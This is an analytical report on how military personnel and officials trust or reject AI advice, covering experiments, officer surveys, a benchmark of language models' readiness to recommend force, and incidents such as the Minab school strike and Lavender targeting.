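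A real effect can also fail to reach statistical significance. For correct labels in the clearer footage with the camera and the rifle, the margin of error includes a change of about ten percentage points in either direction when a decision is evenly balanced, which would matter a great deal in a decision to shoot. The experiment had no human observer calling out "camera" or "rifle" over the radio, so it can't show whether the trainees would have listened to a colleague.

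### Why the findings diverge

| Study | Sample | Task | Human comparison | Accuracy of the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Yes | Unknown | More approvals for human sources, especially at high collateral damage; more detail closed the gap |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Simulated decisions to kill | No | Random | Participants often reversed decisions when a robot disagreed |
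| *Robots in the moral loop* | 62 US cadets | Trade soldiers' lives against civilians' | Yes | No agreed right answer | About half moved for either adviser, and most of those moved again |
| Marchand and colleagues | 37 student pilots, 37 operational crew | Choose between conflicting target images | Yes | Stated on screen | The more reliable adviser usually won, with a lean towards the human |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | No | Correct and incorrect labels equally common; trainees knew of possible errors | Labels had no detectable effect |

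The three studies that compared human and AI advice suggest that the source matters most when people have little other information. The French crews had two equally plausible images and a reliability figure, and they tended to favour the human's advice. The Israeli personnel did the same until they received more detail about the target. The American cadets could read the consequences of every option, and the type of adviser made no visible difference. The aircraft experiments, in which people looked at the aircraft themselves before receiving advice, also found little difference. This explanation is based on a few studies that differ in many other ways, but an experimenter could test it by varying the amount of evidence within one task.

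Holbrook's civilians and the Australian trainees both received unreliable advice from a machine, but they responded in opposite ways. The trainees had military training, a warning about errors and moving footage that they could keep watching. The labels also simply appeared in the footage, whereas the robot contradicted people after they had made a choice. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that students resisted a wrong answer on a screen far better than one that a language model argued for in conversation. Military training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the American cadets were also future officers and half of them changed their minds.

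The participants also differed in whether they could refuse to strike. An Israeli participant who distrusted the machine could stop the strike by withholding approval. A French pilot had to choose one of the two images, so rejecting the drone's choice meant attacking the place the controller had picked. Reluctance to follow a machine therefore saves lives only if the weapon cannot fire without a human's approval. If a system fired unless someone objected in time, an officer who hesitated would let the strike happen.

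## How do senior officers judge AI advice on strategy and crises?

Senior American officers say they trust a military AI more when it is precise, leaves humans some control and is used for something other than strikes. There is much less evidence on whether they would follow an AI's advice about blockading a port or starting a war, and hardly any that compares such advice with the same advice from a person.

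### Advice that is hard to check

People can often find out later whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. But if an AI system interprets an adversary's troop movements as preparation for an attack, and the president follows its recommendation to strike first, nobody will ever know whether the attack would have come. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call a failure of AI advice on going to war "unfalsifiable". They contrast it with a failure in cryptography, which can come to light because the enemy reads the message and acts on it.

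They add that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, and that a war involves many decisions to use force but only one to start it. Developers therefore have few past cases to train a system on, and those cases may not fit the next crisis. Human strategists have the same problem, because no general has advised on enough wars for anyone to work out how often his advice is right.

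Some parts of strategic advice can be checked. If an adviser gives an 80 per cent chance that the adversary will mobilise within a month, researchers can score that forecast, as Friedman did with officials' estimates. But the decision to fight also depends on how much a government values an ally's territory relative to its own soldiers' lives, and an adviser's record of accuracy cannot settle that. Over-trust and under-trust are therefore much easier to define for the factual parts of the advice than for the recommendation as a whole.

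Intelligence analysts, lawyers and military staff also work on strategic advice before a political leader decides. According to Müller and colleagues, AI could contribute at several levels of this work, from spotting vehicles in an image to finding patterns in enemy communications and proposing courses of action. A conclusion that began with a machine may therefore reach the leader as the analysts' view. If she doesn't know AI was involved, she won't be prejudiced against it, but she also won't know to allow for its weaknesses.

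### What war college officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. Lushenko's earlier article on the same survey, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

The study is a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products or policies whose features vary at random. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and how many friendly soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted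 the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed trust on average.

| Change in the description | Change in trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths, from the lowest level to the highest | −0.31 |
| Precision, from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control, from shared with humans to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Regulation, from none to international | +0.09 |
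| Purpose, from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission, from medium to high | +0.05 |

One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25 here, so maximum precision raised trust by a little under half a step, and the worst civilian toll lowered it by about one and a quarter steps. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it.

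The officers trusted systems that shared control with people more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Autonomy lowered trust further when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote of strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy."

The officers' average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They seem to have cared more about whether there were rules than about who made them, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation.

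He also describes military personnel as sceptical of AI, but on the whole these officers leaned towards trusting it, although they set conditions on their trust. Average trust was about 0.65, or 3.6 on the original scale, which is between the midpoint and "trust". Even at the highest level of civilian deaths, it was 0.47, just below the midpoint.

A bigger problem is that the experiment was hardly about strategic advice. The officers rated a technology that US Army forces used in a war, and none of them read a recommendation about a crisis. In 2024, Lushenko presented the survey as a study of working with machines on the battlefield. In the 2026 paper, he presents it as a study of strategic decision-making, arguing that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. He may be right, and he cites a study of senior British officers that points the same way. But he also cites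 research, including his own work with Robert Sparrow, which found that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He suggests that scholars who doubt his assumption repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, which would be a much better test.

The descriptions also told officers the outcome, including how many civilians died. This information produced the largest effect in the study, but someone deciding whether to follow advice in a crisis wouldn't have it. Officers would presumably also think less of an artillery battery that killed hundreds of civilians, but the study included no human adviser or human-operated weapon for comparison, so it can't show whether their judgments depended on the use of AI.

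### Older officers and cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

The cadets' tolerance of lower precision might not be reckless, because the descriptions stated the system's precision, the civilian deaths and the contribution to the mission separately. A cadet who reads that a system killed almost no civilians and helped greatly to win the war has little reason to worry that its precision was only moderate. An older officer may still worry because he doubts that such good results would last. In real life, low precision usually means more wrong targets, so the same tolerance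 would be dangerous.

Lushenko reports that neither the senior officers in the war college survey nor the cadets in his work with Sparrow wanted to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

The West Point cadets, however, doubted AI's accuracy and seldom changed an answer on its advice. The two groups of cadets came from different institutions and did different tasks, so it is unclear whether young officers in general trust AI more than their commanders do.

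### From stated trust to behaviour

Ratings like these help predict which systems officers will welcome. Many of the people Lushenko surveyed will help decide what the armed forces buy and how they train with it, and they can block a system they dislike. The ratings were also fairly stable. When he showed officers the same description before and after the nine tasks, their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time.

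But even a stable opinion can predict behaviour poorly, as the weak link between trust and reliance in the civilian studies suggests. Senior officers know that their profession expects them to insist on human control, and Lushenko accepts that people may say they trust AI, or adopt it, partly because of what those around them do. He also notes that his survey did not reproduce the stresses of a real crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

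Newer surveys have similar limits. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports on a survey of Americans in these roles that ran from April to July 2026. Most expected AI to be as capable as humans within a few years, and over half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable. These answers don't show whether an official would trust AI advice, since someone with both beliefs might rely on an AI's analysis because of its abilities or refuse to read it because of the danger.

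Simulations come closer to showing how people actually behave. The political scientist Christopher Whyte ran two in which military and policy professionals faced a crisis with no AI, with AI to aid their decisions, or with AI that had authority to act. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis. Their hesitation fits the war college officers' dislike of full autonomy. The results also suggest that AI advice may cause little alarm as long as a person makes the decision, and armed forces say they intend to use AI this way.

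*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) found in two experiments on cyber conflict that technical expertise helped people judge how useful and credible an input was. But when people believed a human was involved in the process, this benefit shrank and they became willing to act on less information. Human oversight may therefore raise officers' trust partly because each person assumes that someone else has already checked the machine's work.

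### The same assessment under two labels

There is no good estimate of how much more or less weight senior officials give a crisis assessment when it is labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. An experimenter could measure this source effect by giving officials the same assessment under either label. Whyte's 2023 experiments come closest, because they examined how elite decision-makers see AI inputs, but the findings he summarises concern expertise and human involvement and don't include the size of this effect.

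The public is easier to study than senior decision-makers. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans read AI-written messages on four policy issues, labelled as written by an AI, as written by a human, or not at all. The labels may not change how persuasive a message is. However, a minister has far more experience of policy than these readers and far more reason to ask where a memo came from.

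*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a 2024 report from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, found that British national security decision-makers were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine their causes. They might accept an AI system's count of the ships leaving a port but doubt its explanation of why the ships left. Strategic advice depends heavily on judgments about causes, so officials who trust AI to identify events may still resist its advice on strategy.

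Wargames with experienced players have mostly not studied how they judge AI advice. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a crisis game with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. One group knew how far a rival nuclear power relied on AI and the other did not, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Neither group received advice from an AI. Their first responses to the crisis showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 29 players, the share choosing a given option would have had to differ by around 35 percentage points to be significant. CSIS concludes that the risk probably lies more in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis, which this game did not vary.

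### Hawkish machines

Hawkish advisers seem to have moved American presidents towards force during the Cold War. Language models also differ in how readily they recommend force. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, swapping the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state rejects an old border treaty and can either accept the existing border or send forces to occupy the disputed area.

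In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45 per cent when a scenario offered only two options. A larger version of the same Llama model chose force much less often, so the maker alone doesn't explain the differences. The available options also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more aggressive models when it had two options, but it usually threatened force instead when it could.

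The advice also depended on which country was asking for it. In the two-option scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. Part of this gap could arise because different scenarios suit different countries, but the results were mostly the same when the researchers used only scenarios common to all five.

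These models are now old. The researchers ran the commercial ones on 13 December 2024, and companies have since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence of which current model is most hawkish. In the more recent *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, with options ranging from surrender to nuclear launch. But the models played the leaders, and a model might act differently as an adviser.

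The benchmark shows that a ministry could change the advice it receives by changing its AI supplier, even if nobody intended to change policy. It doesn't show that any model gave bad advice. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no objectively correct answers, and a state that never uses force may invite attack.

A leader needs to know about such tendencies to interpret the advice. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, force would be the right choice in 30, judged with perfect hindsight. Two systems, one cautious and one hawkish, recommend force about as often as Claude and Llama did in the benchmark.

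| | Cautious system | Hawkish system |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends force when it is right (of 30) | 12 | 23 |
| Recommends force when it is wrong (of 70) | 5 | 22 |
| Chance that force is right if the system recommends it | 71% | 51% |
| Chance that force is right if the system advises against it | 22% | 13% |

In this invented example, the systems are equally good at telling the two kinds of crisis apart (d′ is about 1.2 for both) and differ only in how readily they recommend force. A recommendation is therefore stronger evidence when it goes against the system's usual leaning, as when the cautious system recommends attacking or the hawkish one recommends holding back.

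People routinely allow for the known leanings of human advisers. A president who has worked with a hawkish defence secretary for two years expects him to favour force, and takes notice when he doesn't. A language model has no career from which a president could learn its leanings. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* warns that models which favour escalation could make policy analysis more aggressive. That would happen if officials took the advice at face value, but they might also discount it too heavily because it came from a machine.

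Some evidence hints that officials would be less receptive to a call for force from an AI than from a person. The Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when an AI supplied the intelligence, and the war college officers trusted AI less for strikes than for collecting intelligence. But approving one strike is very different from choosing a strategy, and the war college finding doesn't compare AI with humans. Researchers could test the question directly by giving officials advice to escalate or to hold back and attributing each to either a human or an AI. Resistance to the AI only when it favoured force would suggest that officials are wary of machines recommending violence, while resistance to both kinds of AI advice would suggest that they are wary of machines in general.

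### A machine in the meeting

Leaders usually hear advice in a group, where people may suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, a pattern psychologists call groupthink. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, argue that an AI adviser could either disrupt groupthink or make it worse. They base this on a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, so their claim is an informed argument rather than an experimental finding.

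An AI could disrupt groupthink by criticizing the plan everyone prefers or suggesting options nobody has raised. But it could deepen groupthink if the group believes the AI knows best, which one expert compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Analysts may then hesitate to contradict the AI, especially when time is short.

When the workshop's organisers offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that recommended military action, the experts immediately asked how it worked and why it had made those recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. They treated the assistant as one more adviser that had to earn their confidence rather than deferring to it, and checking its advice took time. But the organisers had invited these experts to think about AI, and a tired committee meeting late at night might ask fewer questions.

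Deferring to an AI can make a group less accurate even when the AI is more accurate than any of its members. Suppose five officials must judge whether an adversary will attack within a week, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and follow the majority, they will be right 84 per cent of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the group will be right only 80 per cent of the time, and its unanimity will make it look more certain than before. Real officials' opinions are seldom independent, so following the majority would improve their accuracy less, and deferring to the AI might then be an improvement.

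Assessments can lose their independence in the same way before advisers meet. If the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies all consult the same model, a president may hear three matching assessments that depend on that one model's output. Separate systems would not necessarily solve this. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the best-funded agencies will probably build the best systems, and that if the Pentagon's is the most powerful, the military view could carry more weight in a crisis.

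## What do real failures show about trust in machine advice?

In real failures, people who could have prevented a disaster have sometimes accepted wrong output from a machine and sometimes acted against correct output. These cases can't show which mistake is more common, or whether human advisers would have done better. The public record is also limited, particularly for the recent cases, where most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

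### Older automation

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles. In their 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, however, reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship.

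The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation, because the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical of the system and to identify radar contacts themselves. Some of their evidence for this is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown.

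However, misreading an altitude is different from deciding to distrust it. The sailors expected an attack and may have seen what they expected, and they could have misheard a lookout for the same reason. The electronic evidence was also less clear than "Aegis worked correctly" suggests. The Navy's inquiry found that a crew member had picked up a military identification code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew could have checked the altitude on their own consoles, and it is still unclear why nobody corrected the mistake.

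During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot missiles shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

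Kahn and colleagues blame the Army's policies more than the individual operators. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. But in some incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This is an error of commission, but soldiers who fire quickly because they were trained to may not particularly trust the machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and procedures.

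Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rejected a machine's warning and was right. In September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors to an attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar could have confirmed a launch, but only several minutes later.

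Petrov could have reached the same conclusion while thinking quite highly of the system. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system would certainly detect one but also raised a false alarm on one night in a thousand. The chance that an alarm was real would then be about

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01

These numbers are invented, but they show that it can be right to disbelieve even a fairly reliable alarm when the event is rare enough. The same argument would apply to a human observer who reported five missiles, so the case doesn't show that Petrov was especially wary of machines. How close the world came to war is disputed. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one officer could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several sources.

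### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine revealed the Lavender system in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating, summarising the report, writes that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

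At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 people in under six hours. If a tenth of them were wrongly flagged, the list would include about 100 mistakes, and a check on sex would remove only the women among them. For everyone else, the officer would be as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice.

Even this would not prove that the officers overestimated the system. An officer who knows that it is right 90 per cent of the time, and has orders to accept that error rate, may approve every name while judging the system's accuracy correctly. The most important decision would then be the commanders' decision to accept so many mistakes. The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. According to +972, it came from checking several hundred people for links to Hamas, but a person can have such links without being a lawful target.

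The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Officers could still have approved targets in 20 seconds despite that requirement. But six officers' accounts can't establish how most of their colleagues behaved, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from an AI. Only the approval records could show how often officers approved targets without properly checking them.

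### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Commanders believed the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation.

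A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

It is less clear how anyone noticed the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that officials examined the report more closely before the planned boarding, realized its contents came from AI and found the chatbot's mistake. Keating writes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the error was found. A routine check would mean that the military's safeguards worked, though very late, but if the discovery depended on one official happening to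 be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. Hindustan Times found no official statement from the Pentagon or the command involved.

Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who could presumably have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the reporting on the manifest, although nobody has said publicly what the analyst checked. It doesn't describe the commanders well, because they received a report that looked like any other and, as far as they knew, were trusting a human analyst. They might have been more careful if someone had told them that the conclusion came from a chatbot.

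Poor analysts misled commanders before chatbots existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or explain its uncertainty. She thinks AI makes this worse by making it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

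### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

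The error began with an old record in the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that the site had new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

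A New York Times report, cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, found that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show the walls and the pitch already there in about 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the military's imagery was older than reported, or it showed these changes and nobody recognised the site as a school.

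Staff then fed the site's old record into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day, according to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They don't say whether the software ranked the site or whether people used the software to rank it. Either way, the recommendation depended on the old record. A perfect program for choosing among Revolutionary Guard facilities might still have chosen the school from that record, and so might a careful officer reading it on paper.

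The better evidence of misplaced trust in Maven concerns what it failed to flag. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected the software to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version did not check the intelligence as staff had expected, or did not check it well enough, but it does not show that Palantir had promised such a check.

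CNN's reporting points to a different mistake, in which senior commanders set aside a system's alerts because they wanted to move quickly. In July 2026, three sources told the network that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts saying that some records needed to be verified again (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the sources said that the decision to set the alerts aside directly contributed to the strike on the school (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*).

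If both reports are accurate, some people relied on a warning that never came, and others ignored warnings they received. Calling the whole episode over-trust in AI would leave out the second mistake. One of CNN's sources said the information was obviously old, so the commanders who ignored the warnings may have believed them and decided that speed mattered more.

The planners were in a hurry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who assess the danger to civilians, leaving one person on a Central Command team that had once had ten. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. A review might have found the school, which operated openly and, according to Military Times, had its own website. But Bloomberg's sources were not sure that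 a review would have led to a warning.

The Pentagon had not released its report by October 2026, although officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources saying that senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections. The finding that people relied too much on AI therefore comes from officials' descriptions of the investigation, and outsiders can't yet examine the evidence. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

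### A human mistake in Belgrade

An old database also contributed to a failure of human advice. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. The CIA had proposed the target, and one of its officers had tried to locate it from street addresses, using a method meant for finding one's position on a map in the field. The method led him to the wrong building. The embassy had moved there about three years earlier, but none of the databases the military used to check targets had its current address. Another intelligence officer suspected the building was the wrong one and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

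China did not accept that the bombing was an accident, and some European newspapers later reported that it had been deliberate. If Tenet's account is right, commanders trusted a human adviser's work more than it deserved. They may also have been reassured by the number of people who reviewed it. Three independent reviewers who each catch 70 per cent of errors would together miss fewer than 3 errors in 100. But if all three consult a database with the same wrong address, they may miss the error every time.

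In both the embassy bombing and Minab, the military's records were years out of date, and someone in the intelligence services had noticed a problem, but that information did not reach the decision-makers. This kind of failure can therefore happen without AI. AI could still have made it more likely in Minab by letting planners handle so many targets that nobody had time to look at each one. We can't determine whether it did by comparing Minab with the embassy bombing, because the two campaigns took place 27 years apart and differed in far more than their software.

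### Why cases can't settle the question

The public learns about a biased sample of decisions. A strike on a school produces bodies, photographs and inquiries. If an officer wrongly rejects a sound recommendation to strike, the target usually survives, and if he later kills someone, few people will trace the death to the officer's decision. The public rarely hears about good decisions either. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison told his soldiers not to shoot two men who were firing a machine gun from a car. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story became public when a congressional hearing on military AI opened with it, Military Times reports, but most such decisions leave no record.

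This could make a force that trusts its system too little look as if it trusts it too much. Suppose officers receive 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right. They approve 10 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 300 of the 900 right ones. The 10 wrong strikes may well become news, while the 300 missed targets probably won't. Newspaper readers would conclude that the officers trusted the machine too much, even though they rejected a third of its good advice.

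One disaster also reveals little about a system's reliability. Even if each of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran had carried only a one-in-a-thousand risk of an error like the one in Minab, the chance of at least one such error would have been 63 per cent, assuming the risks were independent. To judge whether planners trusted Maven more than it deserved, we would need the number of errors among all the targets it helped to select. We would also need to know how planners treated targets that human analysts had selected from equally good data to judge whether they trusted Maven more than they would have trusted people.

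Each wartime decision happens only once, so nobody can observe the same decision with a human adviser in the machine's place. Investigators can ask officers what they would have done if an analyst had nominated the target, but the officers may not know. Officers also have reasons to shade their answers, since it may be easier to admit to trusting the software than to ignoring a warning. The company that sold the software has an interest in blaming the data or its customers.

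Several other causes can produce the same behaviour as automation bias. An officer who approves a wrong target within seconds may think the system never errs, or she may have false information from another source, no time to check, or an order to clear the list by morning. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know whether she had contrary evidence within reach, whether she was free to act on it, and how she treated human advice under the same pressure. None of the public accounts of Lavender or Minab includes all of this.

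Knowing the outcome makes it even harder to judge whether someone was right to trust a system. After a false alarm, any doubt about the system looks wise, and Petrov is famous for his judgment because the missiles did not exist. An officer who dismissed a real warning for the same reasons would look reckless, even if she had been right to think a false alarm far more likely. This outcome bias also makes any reliance on the system look excessive after a disaster.

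Armed forces could collect much better evidence than the public has. American law requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties each year, but doesn't specifically require it to say whether AI contributed to them. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. If such reviews covered only strikes, they would miss sound recommendations that officers had rejected. They would also need to include random samples of rejected targets and of targets that human analysts had nominated without AI.

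## What helps reviewers reject wrong advice and keep right advice?

Most remedies change how much advice reviewers accept, but few help them tell right advice from wrong. The most promising remedies give reviewers something to check the advice against, such as the answers to earlier cases, signs of where a system fails, or evidence they can examine themselves. Nearly all the research comes from civilian experiments.

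### Errors in a thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The officer who reviews them approves 55 per cent of the right recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, like the cautious officer in the earlier example. She therefore approves 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 405 right ones.

Suppose a reviewer's superiors think she rejects too many recommendations, so they encourage her to trust the system. If this only removes her bias toward rejection, she will reject fewer right recommendations but approve more wrong ones. To reduce both errors, she has to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

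| Reviewer | d′ (discrimination) | c (caution) | Wrong advice approved (of 100) | Right advice rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.97 | 0.36 | 20 | 405 |
| Encouraged to trust | 0.97 | 0 | 31 | 283 |
| Cautious, with twice the discrimination | 1.93 | 0.36 | 9 | 244 |

Encouraging trust may still be the right policy. It leads reviewers to accept 122 more right recommendations and 11 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile unless a wrong approval does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. This trade-off might be acceptable when the system recommends where to send a surveillance drone, but not when it recommends which house to bomb.

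When reviewers receive more recommendations, they approve more wrong ones, even if they stay just as careful. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited Gospel with raising the number of possible targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Suppose a tenth of the targets were wrong and reviewers approved a fifth of those (both figures are invented). They would approve one wrong target a year at the old pace and 730 at the new one. To approve only one a year at the new pace, they would have to reject 3,649 of the 3,650 wrong targets.

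In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies concerned health care and five concerned national security. The most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong advice, which doesn't capture how often they rejected right advice.

### Training on a system's failures

Training could help reviewers tell right advice from wrong by teaching them which kinds of cases a system gets wrong. If a system confuses ambulances with troop carriers in poor light, a reviewer who knows this can check vehicles filmed at dusk more carefully. A general warning that the system makes mistakes can only make her more cautious about all its advice.

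In a study by Nourani and colleagues that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first. But those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated what the system could do. A course that covers only famous failures might therefore produce officers who reject too much advice.

Kupfer and colleagues studied people who used AI dashboards to select job applicants. Participants checked the recommendations more thoroughly when they knew the AI could make errors, and thorough checking improved their decisions. Emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked. Armed forces often stress that the human remains accountable, but this result suggests that this alone won't make officers check more.

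Knowledge of the subject also helps. Dikmen and Burns found that non-experts relied less on wrong predictions after receiving relevant knowledge about the field. But wrong advice can mislead experienced people too. When Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong AI ratings of mammograms, the accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of the least experienced from 80 to 20 per cent.

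The military evidence is more limited. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but they had not been randomly assigned to their training. Friedman's two minutes of training improved officials' estimates mainly by making the estimates less certain.

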